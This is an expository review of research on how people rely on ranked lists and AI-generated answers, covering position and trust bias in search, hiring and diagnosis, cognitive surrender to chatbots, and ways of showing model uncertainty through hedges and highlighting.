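Researchers who study web search have developed models of how position affects choice. In the *position model*, as *Approximated Doubly Robust Search Relevance Estimation* (2022) sets it out, people select an item only if they examine it and find it relevant, and the chance that they examine it depends only on its rank:

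chance of selection = chance of examining that rank × appeal of the item

Here *appeal* is the chance that someone who examines an item will choose it. Suppose every doctor looks at the first diagnosis on a list and 60% also look at the second. "Mole" is first, with an appeal of 0.30, and "melanoma" is second, with an appeal of 0.45. Doctors then choose mole 30% of the time and melanoma 27% of the time (0.6 × 0.45), although melanoma is the more convincing diagnosis. Melanoma would need an appeal above 0.50 to be chosen more often than mole.

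A researcher who knows the examination rates can undo this effect. For example, dividing 0.27 by 0.6 recovers the appeal of 0.45. However, *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that position bias in a search engine's logs varied with the kind of information people wanted. Rates estimated from web searches are therefore unlikely to suit a diagnostic tool.

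In the *cascade model*, the user reads downwards and stops at the first satisfactory item:

chance of selection = appeal of the item × chance that nothing above it was satisfactory

With the same two diagnoses, doctors choose the mole 30% of the time and melanoma 31.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.45). The models differ more when the top answer is more convincing.

| Appeal of first item | Appeal of second item | Chance of choosing the second: position model | Chance of choosing the second: cascade model |
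|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 27% | 31.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 27% | 18% |

In the position model, the second item's chance of being clicked doesn't depend on what is above it. In the cascade model, a plausible wrong answer at the top is more harmful than an implausible one, because more people stop there and never see the right answer further down.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and tested how well several models explained the resulting clicks. The cascade model best explained the effect of position in the early ranks, while simple position models fitted poorly.

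The cascade is only an approximation. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reported the eye movements of 29 students who answered ten questions using Google. Before clicking on the first result, students had looked at the second 57% of the time, which would never happen in a strict cascade. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the first 74% of the time and the second 83% of the time, while in a strict cascade they would always have looked at both.

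### Saving effort and trusting the ranker

People may favour the top of a list because they stop reading early to save effort. They may also read several entries but judge the top one more favourably because the system put it there, which search researchers call *trust bias*. The difference matters to designers because persuading people to read the whole list would address only the first cause.

*Approximated Doubly Robust Search Relevance Estimation* adds trust to the position model by allowing for mistakes that depend on rank. If *r* is the chance that an item is relevant, then:

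chance of selection = chance of examining that rank × [*r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *e*]

Here *h* is the chance that someone who examines an item at that rank selects it if it is relevant, and *e* is the chance that they select it if it isn't. Suppose *e* is 30% in first place and 10% in second. Even doctors who read both entries will then accept a wrong diagnosis three times as often when it comes first. If saving effort were the only cause of position bias, neither *e* nor *h* would change with rank. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) cites evidence from services that search people's stored files and emails, where a model that includes both effort and trust describes clicks better than one that leaves out trust.

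Joachims and colleagues tried to separate the causes by secretly reordering search results for another 22 students. Some students saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results in reverse. None of them suspected that results had been reordered. Separate judges compared the short summaries Google displayed for each result.

Joachims and colleagues looked at cases where a student who saw the results in normal or swapped order clicked on only one of the top two. When the judges preferred the first result's summary, students chose that result in 34 of 36 cases. When the judges preferred the second, students still chose the first result in 15 of 24 cases. The researchers suggest trust as the reason, because students in the eye-tracking group had looked at the top two results about equally often. But many of those students clicked on the first result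 without looking at the second, so the preference may come partly from saving effort.

Students who saw the reversed order partly compensated by looking further down the page, and the average rank of the results they clicked on went from 2.7 to 4.0. The judges still rated their choices as slightly less relevant than those of students who saw the normal order. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, also found that students favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. The two papers share several authors and the same experimental design, so neither independently confirms the other.

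A 2016 German replication by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, had a more reassuring result. The researchers gave 25 students the same three kinds of results page. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but less on what they clicked. In the reversed group, about half the first clicks were on Google's best result, although it was at the bottom of the page. Many of the students were studying library science or a related subject, which may have made them unusually careful searchers. The students also rated the relevance of the results after each task, so they may have given higher ratings to results they had already chosen.

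People can favor answers near the top of a list to save effort, even when the list isn't ranked. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) asked online workers to pick the most correct answer to questions from a forum for English learners. One group saw the answers in random order with no scores. These workers preferred answers near the top when there were eight, but chose the second slightly more often than the first when there were only two. This suggests that they were saving effort, because reading two answers takes little work. Trust could still have played a part if some workers assumed that the best answers came first, as the best answers often do on such forums.

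Position bias can also stop people finding what they need. In Guan and Cutrell (2007), *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people found the right search result less often and took longer to find it when it was low on the page.

### Ten million recommendations

Laboratory studies of search use small groups who know researchers are watching them. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by analysing ten million reading recommendations made to users of the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. An automated system delivered the recommendations in sets of six and shuffled about half the recommendations before displaying them.

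In shuffled lists, Sowiport users clicked on the top recommendation 53% more often than expected if position had no effect, and JabRef users did so 87% more often.

Quality also affected clicks. On Sowiport, users clicked the recommendation that the system rated best 29% more often than average for its position, wherever the shuffle had put it. They clicked documents picked at random from the whole library less than a tenth as often as the system's usual recommendations. Position therefore seems to have mattered mainly when users were choosing among items of similar quality.

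The logs can't show why the top item did better, because they don't record which items people read. Users didn't know that the order was random, so they had some reason to trust it. A bad click on a reading recommendation wastes only a few seconds, so people also have little reason to compare all six. Collins and colleagues cite a smaller study by Teppan and Zanker, in which position mattered less than an item's desirability when researchers encouraged participants to examine the list closely.

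The effect of position can also grow over time, because many systems learn their rankings partly from what earlier users chose. An item that starts near the top gets more clicks, which help to keep it there. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the Music Lab experiments, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and could see how often others had downloaded each one. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict when the site listed them by popularity than when it arranged them at random in a grid. Early advantages may fade, since a later analysis found that popularity matched the songs' appeal more closely as choices accumulated.

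### Choosing people for a job

Position also affects choices that matter more than a click, such as whom to hire. Sühr and colleagues asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers on a site resembling TaskRabbit. For each of three jobs, participants saw ten workers on one page and picked four, in order of preference. They saw each worker's number of completed tasks, share of positive reviews and reliability. The researchers told them that an algorithm had ranked the workers using full résumés, which gave participants a reason to trust the order.

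The researchers estimated how much rank mattered after allowing for each worker's record, gender and job. In the simpler of their two models, putting a worker about three places lower roughly halved the odds that a participant would pick that worker first, and reduced the odds of including the worker among the four choices by about a fifth. The other model allowed these factors to affect each other, and its estimates were smaller but still statistically significant. Scrolling can't explain the effect, because all ten workers fitted on one page.

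Each list had seven men and three women, and TaskRabbit had placed most of the women in the bottom half. Some participants saw this order, some saw the same workers in a random order, and some saw them in an adjusted order that moved the women to second, fourth and sixth.

| Job | Women among first choices: original, random, adjusted order | Women among all four choices: original, random, adjusted order |
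|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3%, 22.0%, 27.7% | 23.3%, 27.3%, 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6%, 22.3%, 28.7% | 29.9%, 30.5%, 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7%, 24.5%, 27.8% | 28.5%, 31.3%, 32.9% |

Changing the order had a large effect on who came first and a smaller effect on who was among the four. Rank may therefore affect an employer with one vacancy more than one drawing up a shortlist. The adjusted order seemed to help women most on the list where their records were similar to the men's. It had less effect where the men had completed many more tasks, which suggests that participants used rank mainly to decide between workers with similar records.

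The experiment measured real choices, but no one got a job as a result, and every participant received the bonus promised for a successful recommendation. There was no correct answer, so the results show how much participants relied on rank but not whether they relied on it too much. Professional recruiters might behave differently, although *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research which found that experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI might still accept its inconsistent advice. That research was about AI recommendations in general, not ranked lists.

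### Identifying suspects and diagnosing patients

Employers usually have several acceptable candidates, but an investigator comparing a photograph or fingerprint with a list of possible matches is looking for one person, who may not be on the list. Suppose the right person is on the list in 70 of 100 searches. An investigator who always picks the best match from the list will be wrong at least 30 times, however carefully they compare. Those errors may be hard to notice, because the software fills the list with people who resemble the evidence.

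For doctors, the most likely diagnosis may not be the most important one. If a list correctly puts "mole" first at 80% and "melanoma" second at 12%, a doctor who reads from the top down, like a user in the cascade model, may stop at "mole" and miss a melanoma risk above the 10% biopsy threshold from the earlier example.

Studies of web search may overstate how often professionals stop reading early. In Liao's model of reliance, higher stakes make extra effort more worthwhile, so a doctor has more reason than a web user to read a whole list. But higher stakes won't necessarily reduce trust bias, because a doctor can read every entry and still judge the first one too favourably.

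### Designing a better list

The most direct way to supply what a rank leaves out is to show each item's score or its distance from the next item. An employer could then see that TaskRabbit's top two workers were almost tied and that the third was well behind. In the earlier experiment with 1,000 possible photo labels, the top-10 list included confidence scores, but no group saw the same list without them, so the experiment didn't test whether the scores helped.

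Showing numbers beside the items can also make position bias worse. Burghardt and colleagues showed a second group of workers the forum answers with random vote counts, sorted from most votes to fewest, so the order was random too. These workers favoured the top answers more strongly than the group without vote counts, and when there were eight answers, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time. Unlike these counts, a model's real scores are informative, but people may still give too much weight to small differences between them.

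A list could instead group near-ties into bands. The TaskRabbit list would have its two nearly equal leaders in the top band and the next three workers, who scored between 0.7190 and 0.7241, in the second. Bands may help, since reordering seemed to matter most in the hiring experiment when workers had similar records, but Sühr and colleagues did not test them. Someone still has to come first within each band, and a boundary can separate two almost identical candidates.

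Collins et al. and Sühr et al. both tested shuffled lists. Shuffling gives every item an equal chance of being at the top, though people still favour whichever item is there. This is fairer to job candidates when many employers see the list, but it can make an individual user's decisions worse. Suppose a model gives five diagnoses that are right 60%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time. A doctor who always takes the first one will be right 60% of the time with the ranked list and 19% with a shuffled one. Shuffling only the items that are nearly tied would keep most of the useful information.

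Interfaces could also have users judge each candidate before they see the ranks. This makes users read every entry and keeps the system's order from influencing their first opinion. They can still use the ranks afterwards as a second source of evidence. None of the experiments on ranked lists described above tested this. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of single recommendations, answering first had mixed effects. Judging every candidate would also take a lot of time on a long list.

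Finally, a list can include "none of these" as an explicit choice. Web users can already click on nothing and search again, but participants in the hiring experiment had to pick four workers, however poor the candidates were. In the closest test, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment with unordered sets, people did better without such an option, but those sets usually contained the right answer. In the example of the 100 searches, the right person is missing 30 times, and an investigator without a "none of these" option would have to name the wrong person in each of those 30 searches.

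## How readers judge whether generated text is right

A ranked list places some answers above others, but a paragraph from a language model usually comes without a score or any alternatives, so readers have to judge from the text itself how much to rely on it. A patient reading about a mole may have little to go on except cues such as how long the advice is, how fluent and confident it sounds, or how quickly it appeared.

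### Why cues that work for people can fail for AI

These cues have some value when the adviser is a person. People who are guessing often hesitate, so a colleague's prompt, definite answer is evidence that they know.

Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure in 90% of their right answers but only 30% of their wrong ones. By the odds rule, a listener who hears a sure answer should raise their estimate of the chance that it is right from 70% to 88%. If a language model is also right 70% of the time but sounds sure in every answer, its tone doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the estimate should stay at 70%. Someone who reads the model's tone as they would the colleague's will be 18 percentage points too confident.

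The psychologist Clara Colombatto similarly says in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that people usually show how confident they are, and listeners take this into account, but AI lacks those cues. Readers may then assume that the AI is confident. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments with between 52 and 113 participants each. Participants watched human and AI agents make perceptual choices and rated how confident each agent seemed. The ratings depended on how hard the choice was, whether the agent was right and how long it took, but participants also overestimated the confidence of AI agents compared with humans. This is only indirect evidence about generated text, because the agents wrote nothing and the ratings don't measure whether participants would have followed the agents' choices.

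Speed may also work differently for chatbots. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who take a longer wait as a sign of quality may trust slow systems too much. A chatbot can be slow because many people are using it, so response time is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

### Readers' confidence compared with the model's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested directly whether readers can tell from an explanation how likely the answer is to be right. They compared readers' estimates with the model's own confidence, a number that chatbots don't normally display. The three models are now old, and the researchers obtained their confidence in two ways:

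- GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions. Each model gives a probability to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The researchers rescaled these four probabilities to add up to 1, took the most likely letter as the answer and used its probability as the model's confidence.
- GPT-4o mini wrote short answers to trivia questions. The researchers then gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

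Each model also wrote an explanation of its answer. In the first experiment, 122 online participants each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence.

The researchers measured *calibration error* by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of estimates in each band. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment.

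| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
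| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues compare readers with the model on each measure and call the differences the *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap*. With default explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and 2 for GPT-4o mini, whose own confidence was too low. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did little better than chance.

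The calibration gap is the weaker of the two findings. On the exam questions, readers mostly thought the models more accurate than they were. But the researchers had picked questions that spread each model's confidence evenly, which overrepresented hard questions. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the chosen questions and 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o mini on 63% and 85%. A reader who judged a model by its usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the other finding, that readers gave similar estimates for right and wrong answers.

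Part of the reason may be that the researchers gave the model its chosen answer and asked it to explain that answer, so the explanation supported the answer even when the model had given it a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary use, because the most likely continuation of an answer is text that supports it. They also suggest that training models on people's preferences is a possible cause, because people prefer long, detailed explanations. They did not test either idea.

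### Length and wording

In the second experiment, 179 new participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version of about nine words that gave no reasons. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The researchers varied length and wording independently of whether the answers were right, so neither could help participants judge correctness.

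Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers without helping them spot errors. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, and an explanation might help someone who can check its reasoning, though participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% weren't clearly better at this.

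The opening words also had a strong effect, and "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence in answers from all three models. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reused the existing estimates rather than running a new experiment, and kept only those where the wording fit. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between.

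By this estimate, matched wording would close between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, and roughly half or more of the calibration gap. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.65 and calibration error was 20 points, both still better than with default explanations.

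Matched wording did not improve decisions. Participants who read exam questions also answered them, choosing the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. "I am not sure" can warn readers that an answer is doubtful, but readers who don't know the subject still have no better answer. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or leave the question open.

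### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Readers who struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones should also follow wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with 359 people, who each solved seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

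In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% agreement rate includes wrong answers that people would have given unaided. There were probably many of these, because the chatbot's wrong answers were common mistakes and the group without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The comparison between groups is more informative, and it includes puzzles on which people didn't open the chat.

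| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers reduced people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, while access to one that gave right answers raised it by 25. Average accuracy across the two cases was 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. If it had been wrong on one puzzle in ten and people had used it in the same way, they would have got 67% right. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*, and they acknowledge that it is "not inherently irrational".

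Other results in the paper also suggest that people were poor at choosing when to follow the chatbot. In a second experiment, with 485 people, those without a time limit followed right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 75%. Those limited to 30 seconds per puzzle followed right answers 67% of the time and wrong ones 72%, but the time limit had no statistically reliable effect on how selective people were. In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their trust scores.

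In a third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the share of wrong advice people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because people got the money and the feedback together, the result doesn't show which helped. If it was the feedback, the improvement may not carry over to everyday use, where people seldom learn immediately when a chatbot has misled them.

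### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people answered at all, rather than whether they ended up right or wrong, as in the puzzle experiment. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

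In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using the model's saved answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

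| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer: without AI, with AI | Right answers: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3: advice on request, reminders of the stakes | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3: advice on request, reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
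| 4: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Without money at stake, participants lost nothing by guessing wrong, so they had little reason to decline to answer. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, participants without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, which would cost them about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, which would cost them about 36 cents. The stakes made participants with AI more careful, since they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but they still declined to answer far less often than those without AI.

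Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who became more willing to answer can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Guo and colleagues' objection to judging people by outcomes applies here. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know" once it gives an answer. That expectation might have been correct for a better model. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

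People with access to the AI gave far fewer right answers than people without it. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, the two groups would have given about the same number. Some people must therefore have accepted the model's wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have worked it out.

Both papers probably overstate how often AI misleads people in everyday use, since one planted errors in half the answers and the other chose questions because the model failed on them. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily if the advice were usually right. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each takes two minutes to check, a reader would spend 100 minutes per error found, so checking little is reasonable for trivial questions. But a reader used to accepting answers may keep accepting them when a question is unusually hard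 for the model, because the wording may give no sign that the answer is less likely to be right.

### Advice that makes people surer of themselves

Generated advice can also make people more confident in their own work. In the puzzle experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without it. Confidence among those with the chatbot did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In the second film experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it, although people with AI were right only about a third as often.

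Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a task closer to everyday use, in which participants planned four events, including a camping trip and a team-building retreat. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on a seven-point scale. In the first study, 200 people could ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Because the assignment was random, the advice itself must have caused the increase.

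Some of that confidence may have been justified, because participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans, and these participants often did not notice. The instructions in the first study had warned participants that the AI could make mistakes and suggested checking important information.

People also seem to check little in reasoning tasks. Participants in a study by Fernandes and colleagues solved logic problems with a language model and overestimated their scores. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that they often pasted the questions into the chat and accepted its output without challenging it, and that few used the model to double-check their own reasoning. The researchers suggest that a fluent explanation can make people feel they have understood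 a problem more deeply than they have.

Errors like the missing step in the event plans are particularly hard to notice. A reader may recognise a false sentence because it conflicts with something they know, but to notice an omission they need their own idea of what a complete plan would contain.

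## Showing uncertainty inside generated text

Marking the doubtful parts of a text might help readers who can't identify them on their own. This is harder than attaching a score to a label, because one text can contain many claims. If an AI gives a patient ten statements about a mole, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95^10).

Either number could mislead the patient. If the interface shows 95%, the chance that each statement is right, the patient may not realise that there is a 40% chance of at least one error in the text. Showing 60%, the chance that all ten statements are right, may lead the patient to think that four of them are wrong, when on average only one in 20 is. The 60% also assumes that errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance that the whole text is right is higher, up to 95%. Neither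 number shows where an error is, so the patient would have to check all ten statements to find it.

### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty by whether they use word probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's own statements. None of these methods directly measures whether a claim is true.

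A language model writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, and gives each possible continuation a probability. A low probability can reflect conflicting evidence about the facts, or just several good ways to phrase the same thing. Suppose a model is about to name a skin lesion and gives "ordinary mole" 45%, "benign naevus" 40% and "melanoma" 15%. The first two mean the same thing, so the model gives a harmless lesion 85%, but the phrase it writes has a probability of only 45%. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model naming a new variable in a program. Many names would work, so each has a low probability, which a programmer may mistake for a sign of error.

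A system can score a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its *n* words, but long answers would then score badly. The usual correction takes the *n*th root of the product. If four words have probabilities of 99%, 99%, 99% and 30%, the product is 29% and the corrected score is 73%. The correction makes long and short answers comparable, but one doubtful word then lowers the score less, and in a medical answer that word may be the diagnosis.

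A system can avoid the problem of phrasing by measuring agreement between repeated answers. It asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same, and reports the share in the largest group. If five answers out of ten are "ordinary mole", four are "benign naevus" and one is "melanoma", the score is 90%, because the first two mean the same thing. The score measures how consistent the model is, so a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times and score 100%. The method also needs ten answers instead of one, and with long texts the software has to match up individual claims across ten versions.

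The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence estimate, either for a whole answer or for each step of an argument. The model generates this estimate as text, so it won't necessarily match the model's accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such estimates are often too high, even when the answer is wrong.

### Hedges

A system can express uncertainty with a *hedge*, a phrase that signals doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web, and most also saw AI answers based on responses that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Half of the AI answers were wrong. In one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such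 as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Right answers | Intention to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
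| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges, so the results don't show that first-person wording works better. The gap in agreement between hedged and unhedged answers was also larger in the impersonal group, where people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones.

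The hedges may have worked partly by making people warier of the whole system. Participants in the first-person group were right on 76% of questions where the AI's answer had a hedge and 74% where it had none, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. But people without AI did at least as well as the first-person group, so the hedges mainly undid the harm from a system that was wrong half the time.

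Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), among the openings tested, people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". The last two mean nearly the same thing, but the gap between them may be partly chance. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each comes from only about 25 responses.

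A random hedge can only make people more careful in general. To guide them to the right answers, hedges have to match the model's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that such matching would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a way to do it automatically:

1. Estimate how confident the original answer sounds, as a range of probabilities, because readers interpret the same words differently.
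2. Correct the middle of that range, using a formula fitted to past answers that were known to be right or wrong.
3. Look up hedges that convey roughly the corrected level of confidence and a similar amount of disagreement between readers.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

The formula in the second step has the same form as Li and Steyvers's model of how people learn to read a score. It multiplies the log odds of the original confidence by one fitted number and adds a second. If those numbers are 0.5 and 0, the formula corrects an answer that sounds 90% certain to 75%, and "certainly" might become "probably".

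In tests on five families of language models, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But language models judged how confident each hedge sounds, so the result doesn't show that people would understand the new wording as intended. Like most recalibration, the formula also normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so if a model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the new wording won't help readers tell them apart. Yeh and colleagues' method can start from word probabilities or repeated answers instead, which may separate right answers from wrong ones better.

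### Marking doubtful words

Unlike a hedge at the start of an answer, highlighting individual words shows which part is doubtful, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found that it matters which words are highlighted. They gave 30 programmers three short tasks in Python, each with a flawed solution written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the words to which Codex had given low probabilities, and one with highlights on the words that programmers were likely to edit. To find the words likely to be edited, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed.

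| Highlights | Average time | Tests the final code passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Improbable words | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Words likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

People were significantly faster when highlights marked likely edits than when they marked improbable words. The speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant. The times are hard to interpret because each task had a ten-minute limit, and 70% of participants ran out of time without highlights, compared with 44% when highlights marked likely edits.

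Participants' edits are clearer evidence that they used the highlights marking likely edits. They changed 65% of the pieces of code marked this way, compared with 47% of the same pieces when nothing was highlighted. They changed 26% of improbable words when these were highlighted and 23% when they weren't. Many of the highlights for improbable words fell on correct code, such as the start of a function, and one participant called them "noise".

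This was close to a best case for highlighting, because people had already corrected the same code that participants saw. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from records of how programmers had changed other code. Even in this study, people with highlights sometimes missed errors. On one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the program pass every test participants could run, but it still failed in a rare case. Three of the nine people who had this highlight submitted code with that error. A similar proportion did so without the highlight, but people with it submitted the faulty code sooner. Highlights also can't mark something the model left out, such as the missing steps in the event plans described earlier.

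### Whole answers, steps and words compared

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 people, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were right on four and wrong on four. They could open the links in each answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others each saw one display:

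- a bar with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with the model's own estimate
- red shading on individual words, which was darker where the word's probability was lower

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
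| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The word-level display raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although it was meant to warn people. Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is that a fluent wrong answer consists mostly of probable words, so the shading marks only a few words and the rest look safe.

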